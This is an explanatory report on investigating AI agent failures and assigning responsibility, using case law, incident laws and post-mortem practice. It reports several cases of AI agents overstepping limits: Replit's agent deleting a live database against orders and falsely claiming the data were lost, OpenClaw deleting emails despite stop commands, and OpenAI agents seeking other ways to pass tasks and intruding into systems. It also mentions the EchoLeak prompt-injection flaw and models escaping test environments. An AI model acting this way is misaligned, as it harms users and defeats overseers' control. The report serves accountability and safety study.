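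The same applies to the decisions that people made. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security test. Staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The intrusion began to develop the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

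The first diagnosis was a security weakness that engineers could fix. The later intrusion showed that this diagnosis was incomplete at best, because the agents still had a reason to look for another weakness. Investigators using CAST, which emphasises failed controls, would ask what the staff on duty saw in June, what authority they had, and why continuing seemed reasonable. The independent review did not cover those questions.

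METR acknowledges that its drafting and editing were affected by concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. In defence of the arrangement, three people could hope to answer only a narrow set of questions in six days, and OpenAI supplied more data each time they asked. A later review could start with the excluded questions. But the word "independent" applies only to the investigation of the agents' conduct during 18 days, not to the decisions that allowed that conduct to continue.

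### How the evidence compares

| Case | Who investigated, with what | What changed the first explanation | Best-supported causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The organisations that ran it, with messages, notes and accounts | A second phase with many simultaneous changes | Missing tools and procedures contributed to the losses: consistent with the record |
| Claude, 2025 | The developer, with server data and limited access to conversations | More user reports, and a program that reproduced one fault | A flaw in a calculation shortcut on TPU chips: confirmed by intervention |
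| Claude Code, 2026 | The developer, with logs, code and sessions supplied by users | Session logs, then tests of single prompt lines | The 25-word instruction lowered one test score: confirmed by intervention, size uncertain |
| Replit | The user, with screenshots, and the company | A successful rollback, which disproved the agent's claim that the data were lost | The agent could reach live data: undisputed, but the reason it acted is untested |
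| AWS | The company, with records it has not published | Nothing that outsiders can check | Excessive permissions and the agent's choice both contributed: consistent with both accounts |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The developer, and outsiders with about 1,300 transcripts | A second intrusion after the first repairs, then broader data | Impossible tasks prompted the search for other ways to pass: consistent with the record |

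The grades follow the scale in the previous section. Anthropic's engineers could rerun a calculation, or remove one line from a prompt and change nothing else, but nobody could repeat a month of shopkeeping or a week in which hundreds of agents influenced one another with comparable effort.

The cases also show that independence and testing do not always go together. A company investigating itself ran both interventions, so outsiders have to trust its choice of what to report. METR's researchers had no stake in OpenAI's product, but they mostly had to infer causes from records that OpenAI had selected. An operator could combine independence and testing by letting an outside reviewer choose one disputed claim and watch staff test it. In the AWS case, staff would rerun the original task in a copy of the environment with two versions of the agent's permissions.

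## Who answers for a failure?

Investigators can establish that a price tool left out the tax without settling who should pay the extra €1,260 for the chairs. It is easy to confuse what caused the failure, who had a duty to prevent it, and who is accountable for it. Being accountable means having to explain the failure to the people it affected and accept the consequences. A company director who had never heard of the purchasing agent did nothing to cause the overspending, but may still have to explain it to a supplier.

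### Cause, prevention and account

Suppose the price tool left out the tax, nobody built a check on the total, and the manager approved an order shown on her screen as "€6,000". The duties might be divided as follows.

| Party | Possible part in causing the failure | Duty to prevent it | Account owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Trained a model that accepts doubtful prices | Test the model and disclose known weaknesses | To the operator, about the model |
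| Operator (the company) | Connected a misleading tool and built no budget check | Choose, limit, test and monitor the agent | To outsiders who lost by the order, and to its own staff |
| Supervising employee (the team leader) | Let the agent buy without a budget check | Limit or stop the agent, as far as the company allows | To the company |
| User (the manager) | Approved the order | State the task accurately and check what the screen shows | To the company, about her request and approval |

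A user outside the company, such as a customer, usually owes no more than an honest description of what happened.

The table leaves out the agent because it can cause a failure but can't hold any of the duties. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) explains why the usual ways of enforcing a duty fail for AI agents. Fines and lost licences deter people who care about money and reputation, but an AI agent by default values neither. These penalties are also designed for disloyal agents, whereas AI agents often fail through incompetence. Developers could try to make agents value their own money or freedom, but an agent with its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. An operator can withdraw or retrain a faulty agent, but people are responsible for that repair.

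*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that holding people accountable will solve only a small share of the problems. It says the law will also need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, as it does with human employees who commit wrongs. This would require a way to identify separate agents with stable, coherent goals. The purchasing agent has no money to pay for the chairs, and it is hard to see how it could be identified in this way, because it is a rented model, a prompt and some notes, any of which the operator might replace next week.

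Some writers fear that this leaves nobody responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that every system of accountability assumes at least one party was involved enough in an outcome, and knew enough about it, to be held responsible, and that groups of people and agents may contain no such party. It cites work that divides the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Separating these gaps makes the problem smaller for operators. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the chairs, but the company can still explain the failure in public and appoint somebody to prevent the next one.

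### The operator answers for its agent as for its own acts

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

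In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

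Rivers reached this decision without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada had supplied no information about how it worked. He asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and found that it had not.

Missing evidence also weakened the airline's case. Its defence based on contract terms failed because it did not produce those terms. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator that cannot produce its agent's logs could face the same inference.

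A German case was a harder test of the principle because the operator argued that nobody could determine the cause. In April 2025, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot wrongly told a questioner that the clinic's two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic said the cause could have been the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only correct information from the clinic's website.

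In May 2026, the court held the clinic responsible, treating the chatbot as a technical means of communication under the clinic's control rather than a third party. As evidence of control, it cited how easily the clinic had stopped the false answers after a warning letter, using a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court added that a careful business would have expected patients to ask about qualifications, and that the clinic was also responsible for its contractor. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

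Using a repair as evidence against the company that made it could discourage quick repairs. US federal courts therefore generally exclude later repairs as proof of negligence, but they can admit them to show who had control if that is disputed.

Two other German rulings involved companies that had built the systems themselves. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling on a false statement by Grok about an association's funding. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The rulings therefore reveal little about how to divide responsibility between an operator and a separate developer.

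All four cases also concern what a system said, rather than actions such as buying the wrong goods or deleting a database. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for extending the principle to agents by analogy with human staff, whose employer is liable for the errors they write and the contracts they sign in its name. The law firm DLA Piper reported in June 2026 that no similar case appeared to have been decided in the United States. In *The emerging common law of chatbots*, the firm suggests that courts may effectively be making companies strictly liable (without proof of fault) for their website chatbots. Strict liability goes further than Rivers, who found a lack of reasonable care.

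Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a good diagnosis remains useful in court. It can show, for example, that a supplier changed a price feed without notice.

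### Responsibility follows control over the factor that failed

Another position is that whoever controlled the part that failed should be responsible. This seems fairer to operators, who rent models they can't inspect and buy tools they didn't write.

EchoLeak was a flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Suppose a law firm had lost a client's documents this way. Microsoft could see and change Copilot's filters, but the firm could not. If each company answers for what it controls, Microsoft answers for the filters and the firm answers for its own choices, such as which mailboxes Copilot could read. This is a sensible way to divide the cost between the two companies, but it is much less useful to the client, who chose the firm, has no contract with Microsoft and can't see the records that would show which part failed.

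The position also depends on having a diagnosis. If the operator, the developer and a tool supplier each controlled one possible cause, and nobody can replay the run, the client might wait indefinitely while the three blame each other. It is better for the operator to compensate the client first and then recover what it can from its suppliers.

Kolt also warns that if liability depends on how much control a company exercises over its agent, the company can reduce its liability by supervising less. He proposes asking instead which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation.

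For the chairs, this points to the operator, because one trial purchase would have revealed the missing tax and the developer did not know the tool existed. But the two parts of Kolt's test can conflict when the party best placed to prevent a failure is a small firm that cannot pay for it, and the wealthy developer who could pay could hardly have foreseen it.

Kolt bases his analysis on the economics and law of agency, which deal with cases where one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). The principal typically knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, and watching more closely uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. An AI agent makes this worse by working faster than anyone can follow. Under US common law, a principal can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising a human agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those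 who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The common law limits this liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, because it could excuse operators for unpredictability they chose to accept.

### The nearest human takes the blame

A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

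Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A maintenance crew trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so staff had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

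The staff did make the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe and kept the reactor running, and other people had designed the control room. Applying the concept therefore means comparing the blame a person receives with the control that person had, rather than excusing everyone who was near a failure.

Companies can easily create the same position by adding a human approval step to an agent. To judge the manager's part in the chair order, investigators should find out whether she had the information, the time and the authority to stop it. If the screen left out the tax, she lacked the information. If the screen showed €7,260 and she approved the order without reading it, she bears some responsibility. But if the company expected her to approve 200 orders a day, it gave her more than anyone could check carefully.

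### Approving each step is not approving the result

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Kida Huang (2026) argues that approval can be nearly meaningless even when the person reads every request. People describe a whole task, but systems ask permission for single operations, and the harm comes from the operations' combined outcome. A log might contain 47 approvals without showing that anyone approved the result.

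The purchasing agent could easily produce such a case by splitting the furniture into seven orders of €900. The manager could reasonably approve each order, since €900 is well within €6,000, yet the total would be €6,300. To approve the outcome, she would need to see the running total beside each request.

Huang's argument is strongest where each step is harmless by itself but the steps together cause harm. It applies less well to Huang's leading example, in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Huang attributes the deletion to many unchallenged operations, but deleting a live database is drastic by itself, and Lemkin had forbidden changes. A confirmation request for that one command might have prevented the loss.

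As a remedy, Huang proposes stating the desired outcome in advance, but another of the cases shows that this can fail too. A researcher at Meta asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent lost this condition from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk. It kept going despite her stop commands until she ended the process by hand. The scaffolding should therefore enforce such a limit, for example by withholding permission to delete, rather than rely on the model's memory.

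For many useful tasks, no one can fully specify the outcome beforehand. Huang, drawing on a framework from Google DeepMind, compares giving an agent such a task to granting it a licence, but leaves open who is responsible when the licensed agent causes harm. Responsibility most naturally falls on the operator, because it chose to grant a wide licence and could have narrowed it.

### Blameless inquiry and just culture

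A blameless post-mortem makes it easier for an employee to admit switching off a budget check. But if nobody ever faces consequences, people harmed by a failure may reasonably feel that the inquiry protects the company. "Just culture", an approach from aviation and health care, tries to reconcile candour with accountability by having an organisation decide in advance which conduct it will punish.

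David Marx, who popularised the idea in health care, argues that organisations should support people who make honest errors, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and discipline the reckless. James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) describes a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether a comparably trained person might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

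In the chair case, a manager who trusted a misleading label made an honest error. An engineer who skipped tests because the whole team always did had a risky habit. Someone who deleted the logs after hearing about the invoice should face discipline. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that the difficult part is deciding who draws these lines. If the executive who rushed the launch decides that the engineer was reckless, the process becomes another way to create a crumple zone.

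The evidence that just culture increases reporting is better than the evidence that it improves safety. In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international aviation safety network, says that reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the new system's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not account for the whole increase, and a rise in reports does not show that accidents fell.

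Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, found that most of the hospitals surveyed had adopted just culture, but with no clear link to better performance. Adopting a policy may be much easier than changing how managers react to mistakes. No study seems to have tested just culture on failures of AI agents.

Companies can reduce the conflict by separating compensation from discipline. The operator can refund a customer at once without deciding whether any employee was at fault. Aviation also separates the inquiry from the lawsuit. In the United States, for example, courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. An ordinary company has no such protection for its post-mortems, and its lawyers may advise writing less down. It should not promise employees that what they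 tell an inquiry will stay confidential unless it knows it can keep that promise.

### Who should investigate?

The parties with the best access to the evidence usually have an interest in the result. If an operator and a software vendor disagree about a failure, the operator benefits if the product is found defective, and the vendor benefits if the failure is put down to user error. Each may hold records that the other needs.

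Developers also decide much of what the public learns. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several incidents from July and August in which models escaped test environments or broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents involving their own models, including one at Anthropic that had gone undetected for months. Outside bodies revealed two more, involving models from Anthropic and Moonshot. Developers deserve credit for disclosing incidents, and they have access that no outsider can match. But nobody can tell from published cases how many failures a company kept private or never looked for.

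If the same model serves as agent and investigator, it has no financial interest in the finding, but it may repeat its own mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of wrong diagnoses. A second reviewer that makes independent mistakes would miss 30% of those, leaving 9% of the total undetected. A second copy of the first reviewer might miss nearly all the same ones, leaving close to 30%. Models from different developers also miss some of the same errors, so adding a reviewer from another developer will help less than this calculation suggests.

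The person leading an inquiry into a serious failure should not be someone who built the agent, approved its launch or is responsible for its budget. A small company could borrow somebody from another department or a business partner. The operator and the vendor should both receive copies of the preserved records, so that neither controls the only version. The investigators should disclose who pays them, who chose their questions and who can remove material from their findings. The terms of METR's work at OpenAI showed that outsiders can investigate honestly and still be unable to examine the most important decisions.

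### Which failures does the law require companies to report?

Most of the new AI incident laws do not apply to an ordinary company that uses an agent. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for deployers | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
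| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers only | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers only | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers only | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

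Article 73 is the only one of the four that can apply to ordinary operators. Providers have up to ten days to report a death the system may have caused, and up to two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The European Commission says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability and build public trust.

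Article 73 also protects the evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Article 73 reporting duty will have little to apply to before December 2027, although the Commission's announcement of its draft guidance gave August 2026 as the starting date. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and a role in receiving serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

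The American laws concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law also protects whistleblowers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. None of the three requires a retailer, hospital or bank to report a failure merely because it uses one of these models.

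None of these laws would require a report about the chair order, but operators still have duties under other laws. If the purchasing agent had exposed customers' personal data, EU data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify the regulator, whether or not AI was involved.

### A named owner for each agent

A company needs to assign these duties to particular people before anything fails. Huang writes that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but names no source for the figure. In interviews for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), people who manage AI risk said they feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks and have no clear owner to switch them off. They also said it is hard to oversee every agent and decision.

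Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, official guidance from 2026, recommends human accountability. Huang says it also calls for risk assessment before deployment, limited permissions, technical controls, testing and continuous monitoring. Huang objects that the framework still relies mainly on identifying risky actions and intervention points in advance, so it may miss a series of individually harmless steps that leads to a bad outcome.

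An owner's name in a register is of little use unless everyone also knows who may decide what. For the purchasing agent, a company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Extend the agent's permissions or spending limit | The agent's owner, with the finance department's agreement |
| Approve a purchase | The employee whose budget pays for it, with the running total on screen |
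| Stop the agent | The owner or anyone on duty, without asking first |
| Preserve the logs and give investigators access | Somebody outside the team that built the agent |
| Restart the agent after a serious failure | The owner, once a reviewer from outside the team agrees |

The owner also needs to know about any agents that the purchasing agent creates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each agent act under a mandate from a principal, and that a new agent generally receive only some of its parent's permissions. The common law is stricter with human agents. Kolt notes that they may normally appoint others only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. An operator could adopt the same rule by having the scaffolding block any new agent the owner hasn't allowed.

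A company can turn the owner into a crumple zone too. If the team leader is registered as the agent's owner but only the sales director can pause it, the team leader will have to explain failures she couldn't prevent. The company should either give her the authority to pause the agent or register the sales director as its owner.

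## What should the post-mortem say, and how is the remedy checked?

An agent's owner has to explain its failures to people who were not involved, usually in a post-mortem. The post-mortem should let readers check each claim against a record and give whoever repairs the agent a way to test whether the repair worked.

### One failure, written up twice

Take the agent that approved an invoice for goods that had not arrived, whose operator replayed the decision with three versions of its memory. With some invented names, dates and record numbers, the post-mortem could read:

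> *The agent approved invoice 4417 before delivery*
>
> *Expected:* The agent approves an invoice only if a delivery record exists. *Actual:* On 3 March, it approved €3,900 without one. Accounts stopped the payment.
>
> *Timeline:* On 12 February, an earlier run saved a long note on the supplier (memory log, entry 88). On 3 March, the agent loaded the note at 10:40 (run log, step 2) and approved the invoice at 10:42 (step 14).
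>
> *Explanations considered:* The note's advice misled the agent, or the note's length caused the error.
>
> *Findings:* In replays, the agent wrongly approved this invoice in 12 of 40 runs with the note, 3 of 40 without it, and 11 of 40 with an equally long note about parking. Including the supplier note raised the failure rate (confirmed by intervention, 95% interval 6 to 39 percentage points). Its advice may have contributed (consistent with the record).
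>
> *Challenge:* The purchasing manager blamed the advice. The parking result is evidence against this but does not rule it out.
>
> *Not examined:* We did not examine other invoices, or whether the agent's input still contained the delivery rule.
>
> *Remedies:* Tom Beck will check the saved input for the rule by 10 March. Ana Ruiz will make the payment system reject goods invoices without a delivery record by 17 March, and will count wrong approvals since the repair on 30 June.

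A bad version can use the same facts:

> On 3 March, our agent relied on a misleading note about a supplier and approved a €3,900 invoice for goods that had not arrived. Thorough testing confirmed that the note was the root cause, as errors fell by 75% without it. We have deleted the note and will improve how the agent handles supplier information, so this cannot happen again.

The 75% is correct, since 7.5% is a quarter of 30%. But the bad version leaves out the parking note, so the tests seem to show that the advice was at fault. "Cannot happen again" contradicts the operator's own results, because the agent still failed in 3 of 40 runs with no note. The action "improve how the agent handles supplier information" is not assigned to anyone, and there is no way to tell when it is finished.

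### What each part is for

A post-mortem should state the expected result first, because that determines what counts as a failure and what counts as a repair. Google compares a bad and a good post-mortem of an outage in which software treated an empty list of machines as "all machines" and erased the disks of a whole class of servers. Google advises giving numbers, or at least an informed estimate, because a team needs to measure a problem to know that it has fixed it.

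The pointers in the timeline let a sceptical reader check the order of events without relying on the team's memory. The good version of Google's post-mortem links its figures to the original data and summarises long logs with links to the full text. It was circulated within a week of the incident's end, while people still remembered the details. A post-mortem of an agent's failure should also give the exact model and system version, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for incident reports.

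Listing the explanations considered shows readers which alternatives the favoured one was compared with, and saves the next investigator from repeating work. Grading each causal claim separately helps keep readers from treating the strong evidence that the note was present as support for the weak claim about its advice.

Recording challenges lets readers judge whether the diagnosis changed because of evidence or pressure. It also shows the purchasing manager that somebody took her objection seriously. The post-mortem also lists what nobody examined, because readers tend to assume that anything it doesn't mention was fine. If the scaffolding had cut the delivery rule from the agent's input, for example, the operator would need to repair that too.

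Remedies need owners and dates. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), drawing on thousands of post-mortems at Google, write in *Postmortem Action Items* that the surest way to leave an action undone is to give it no owner. They recommend starting each action with a verb, limiting its scope and making clear when it is finished. For example, "add an automatic check for format changes" is better than "make sure engineers check the database format". They also advise planning ways to detect the next failure sooner and limit its damage. For invoices, that could be a daily comparison of approvals with delivery records.

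### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

A remedy should change a link in the mechanism that investigators have tested, or else block the harm whatever the cause.

| What went wrong | Where to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input lacked a rule or stated it unclearly | Prompt | Repeat the delivery rule just before the decision |
| A tool returned something misleading | Tool | Make the price tool include tax |
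| The agent could do something harmful without a check | Permission | Have the payment system reject invoices without a delivery record |
| Memory or documents held outdated information | Data | Delete the €7,500 note and give new notes an expiry date |
| The model made mistakes with complete and correct input | Model | Test another model on the saved inputs |
| The agent was unreliable on one kind of task | Task choice | Send invoices for partial deliveries to a person |
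| Failures remained too frequent or harmful after repairs | Withdrawal | Return invoice checking to staff |

An instruction is easy to add to the prompt, but the model then has to follow it every time. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures by agents working on a personal archive and replayed five of them. A written rule against inflated time estimates made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs both with and without the rule. An automatic check for outdated counts did better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left outdated counts in the documents in all three runs without the check, and in neither of the two runs it completed with the check. These samples are tiny, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a study in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

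Hospitals also tend to choose easy remedies. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 4,579 recommendations from hospital investigations. Training was the most common, at 27%, and another 14% were too vague to classify. Less than 7% counted as strong, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, an analysis of 300 investigations, put the share of strong recommendations at 6%. Lea and colleagues warn that there is little evidence for these rankings of strength. Still, telling an agent to be more careful resembles retraining a nurse, because both leave in place the conditions that led to the mistake.

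Remedies can also be too narrow. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested coding agents on security flaws in software that acts on a model's output. In 27.1–44.4% of the failed repairs, depending on the agent, the only problem was that part of the attack still worked. The agents often filtered out particular words and missed equivalent attacks that were worded differently. An operator would make the same mistake by banning the phrase "always reliable" from memory notes.

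### Why a remedy that works does not prove the diagnosis

A remedy may work for a different reason than its designers expected. Deleting the supplier note would reduce wrong approvals whether the cause was the note's advice or its length, but if it was the length, the failures could return with the next long note. Shortening the note to one line that keeps the advice would better distinguish the two causes, because failures should fall if length is the problem and continue if the advice is. The payment block, like Replit's separation of its databases, prevents the harm whatever the cause, so its success is not evidence for any diagnosis.

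*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows how easily a repair can succeed for a reason other than the intended one. In the experiment, Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue with different instructions.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
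| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The name of the check it had failed | 45% |

The calculator's recovery rate of 28% was not clearly better than the 16% from simply trying again (*p* = 0.17), even though most of the failures involved arithmetic. More than half of the calculator's recoveries would be expected from trying again alone. After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, naming the failed check was the only remedy in the table that was convincingly better than a fresh attempt.

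Failures can also become less frequent without an effective remedy. Suppose an agent makes an average of five wrong approvals a month, varying only by chance. It will make ten or more in about one month in 31, and somebody is likely to start an investigation then. The following month will have five on average even if the operator does nothing, so any remedy introduced in between will appear to have halved the failures.

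### How many clean runs are enough?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An operator that repaired nothing would therefore have better than a one-in-three chance of a perfect result. To push that chance below 5%, it needs *n* to be at least

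ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is 58.4 for a 5% failure rate, so 59 runs. For rare failures, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation.

| Failure rate | Chance of 20 clean runs with no repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The operator should choose the row that matches the failure rate it can tolerate, which may be much lower than the rate before the repair. The invoice agent failed in 30% of replays, so nine clean runs would be good evidence of some improvement. But if the agent handles 1,000 such invoices a month, a failure rate of 5% would still mean 50 wrong approvals a month. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the operator needs 299 clean runs, preferably on many different invoices.

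Even 59 clean runs don't show that the failure is gone. If the true failure rate is now 1%, all 59 runs will be clean 55% of the time.

The operator should set the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after each failure, even a useless remedy will eventually produce 59 successful runs in a row. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs to give the same assurance that the failure rate is below 5%.

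### Turning the failed run into a test

A regression test checks, after each change, that an old failure has not returned. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, build such tests from recorded runs. Their software plays back the recorded results of some steps and runs new code for others.

In one of the six examples, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's faulty order and runs the repaired trading tool, which should refuse the order. If the test also replayed the tool's old response, the repaired code would never run, and the test would fail whether or not the repair worked.

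Chawla and Koul's tests distinguished faulty from repaired code in all six cases. However, they wrote the failures, repairs and tests together and simulated the models. Each recording also covers only one input. The tests detected 51 of the 192 small alterations that Chawla and Koul made to the repaired tools. None of the other 141 let the recorded harmful action through, but 110 of them were undetectable by any test built from those recordings. An operator should therefore add variations, such as other suppliers and partial deliveries.

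Playing back a model's recorded response makes a test repeatable. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach at BMW and Amazon Web Services in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. Such a test can check that the payment system rejects a bad approval, but the operator has to run the model repeatedly to check whether it would still approve the invoice. An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, as Huo and colleagues note, so the operator should set a maximum failure rate instead of relying on a single pass.

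### Side effects and model updates

A repair can break something that used to work, especially if an agent writes the repair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of requests to change the same software. For every model, the most common first failure in a chain was carrying out the request but breaking something else (37–55% of first failures). In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), repairs guided by a language model's diagnosis broke 11.8% of previously correct work, and broke more than they fixed. Repairs guided by a rule-based diagnosis broke 1.3%.

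A safeguard can also block legitimate work. In the archive that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, a guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit because its text quoted such a command. The operator of the invoice agent should therefore test the payment block on ordinary invoices as well as on the one involved in the failure. A consultant's invoice, for example, may never have a delivery record, so the block could wrongly stop its payment.

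A model update is a reason to reopen the finding, because the new model may no longer make the old mistake, or may make it more often. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without their fixes. In three of the four tasks that the agent completed, the failure did not occur either way. This is weak evidence that the fixes are obsolete. Two of these tasks did not test whether the fix was still needed, and each condition had only three runs, so a failure that occurs in 30% of runs would be absent about a third of the time.

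Unneeded rules still accumulate. The archive's rule text grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in 41 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording, for each rule, the model version that prompted it and a date to retest it. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so an operator could repeat such tests with each new model. The operator should add the new result to the post-mortem with its date and leave the original finding unchanged, because that finding concerned the old model.

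### Do organisations finish the work, and does it help?

Lunney and colleagues name lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming of action plans at Google. Pope and Sillito's *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 resulting tasks. The median completed task took 68 days, compared with 29 days for other work, and higher priority was not associated with faster completion. Engineers forgot some tasks, partly because nobody clearly owned them.

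About 30% of the 1,362 proposed actions had no link to tracked work, so the completion rate for proposals could be lower than 72.6%. Some lessons never become proposals. In *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), a preliminary study of incident reports, only 29 of 50 lessons had an action attached.

It is much less clear whether finished actions prevent failures. Google reports that three years after the disk-erasing outage, a similar incident did far less damage because of safeguards from the first post-mortem, but this is a single, self-reported case. Pope and Sillito did not measure recurrence. Lea and colleagues reviewed 11 hospital studies, none of which reported recurrence comprehensively, though one noted that similar incidents continued despite repeated investigations. For *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public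 health care, who described recurring incidents, repetitive recommendations and too little checking of whether the recommendations worked.

There seems to be hardly any evidence on whether remedies for AI agent failures stop them from recurring. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, the same kind of failure returned after 39 of the 118 fixes and did not return after 8. The outcome of the other 71 was unknown, usually because less than a week had passed. Nearly half of the fixes only corrected the affected document, so the log provides little evidence of how well preventive remedies work.

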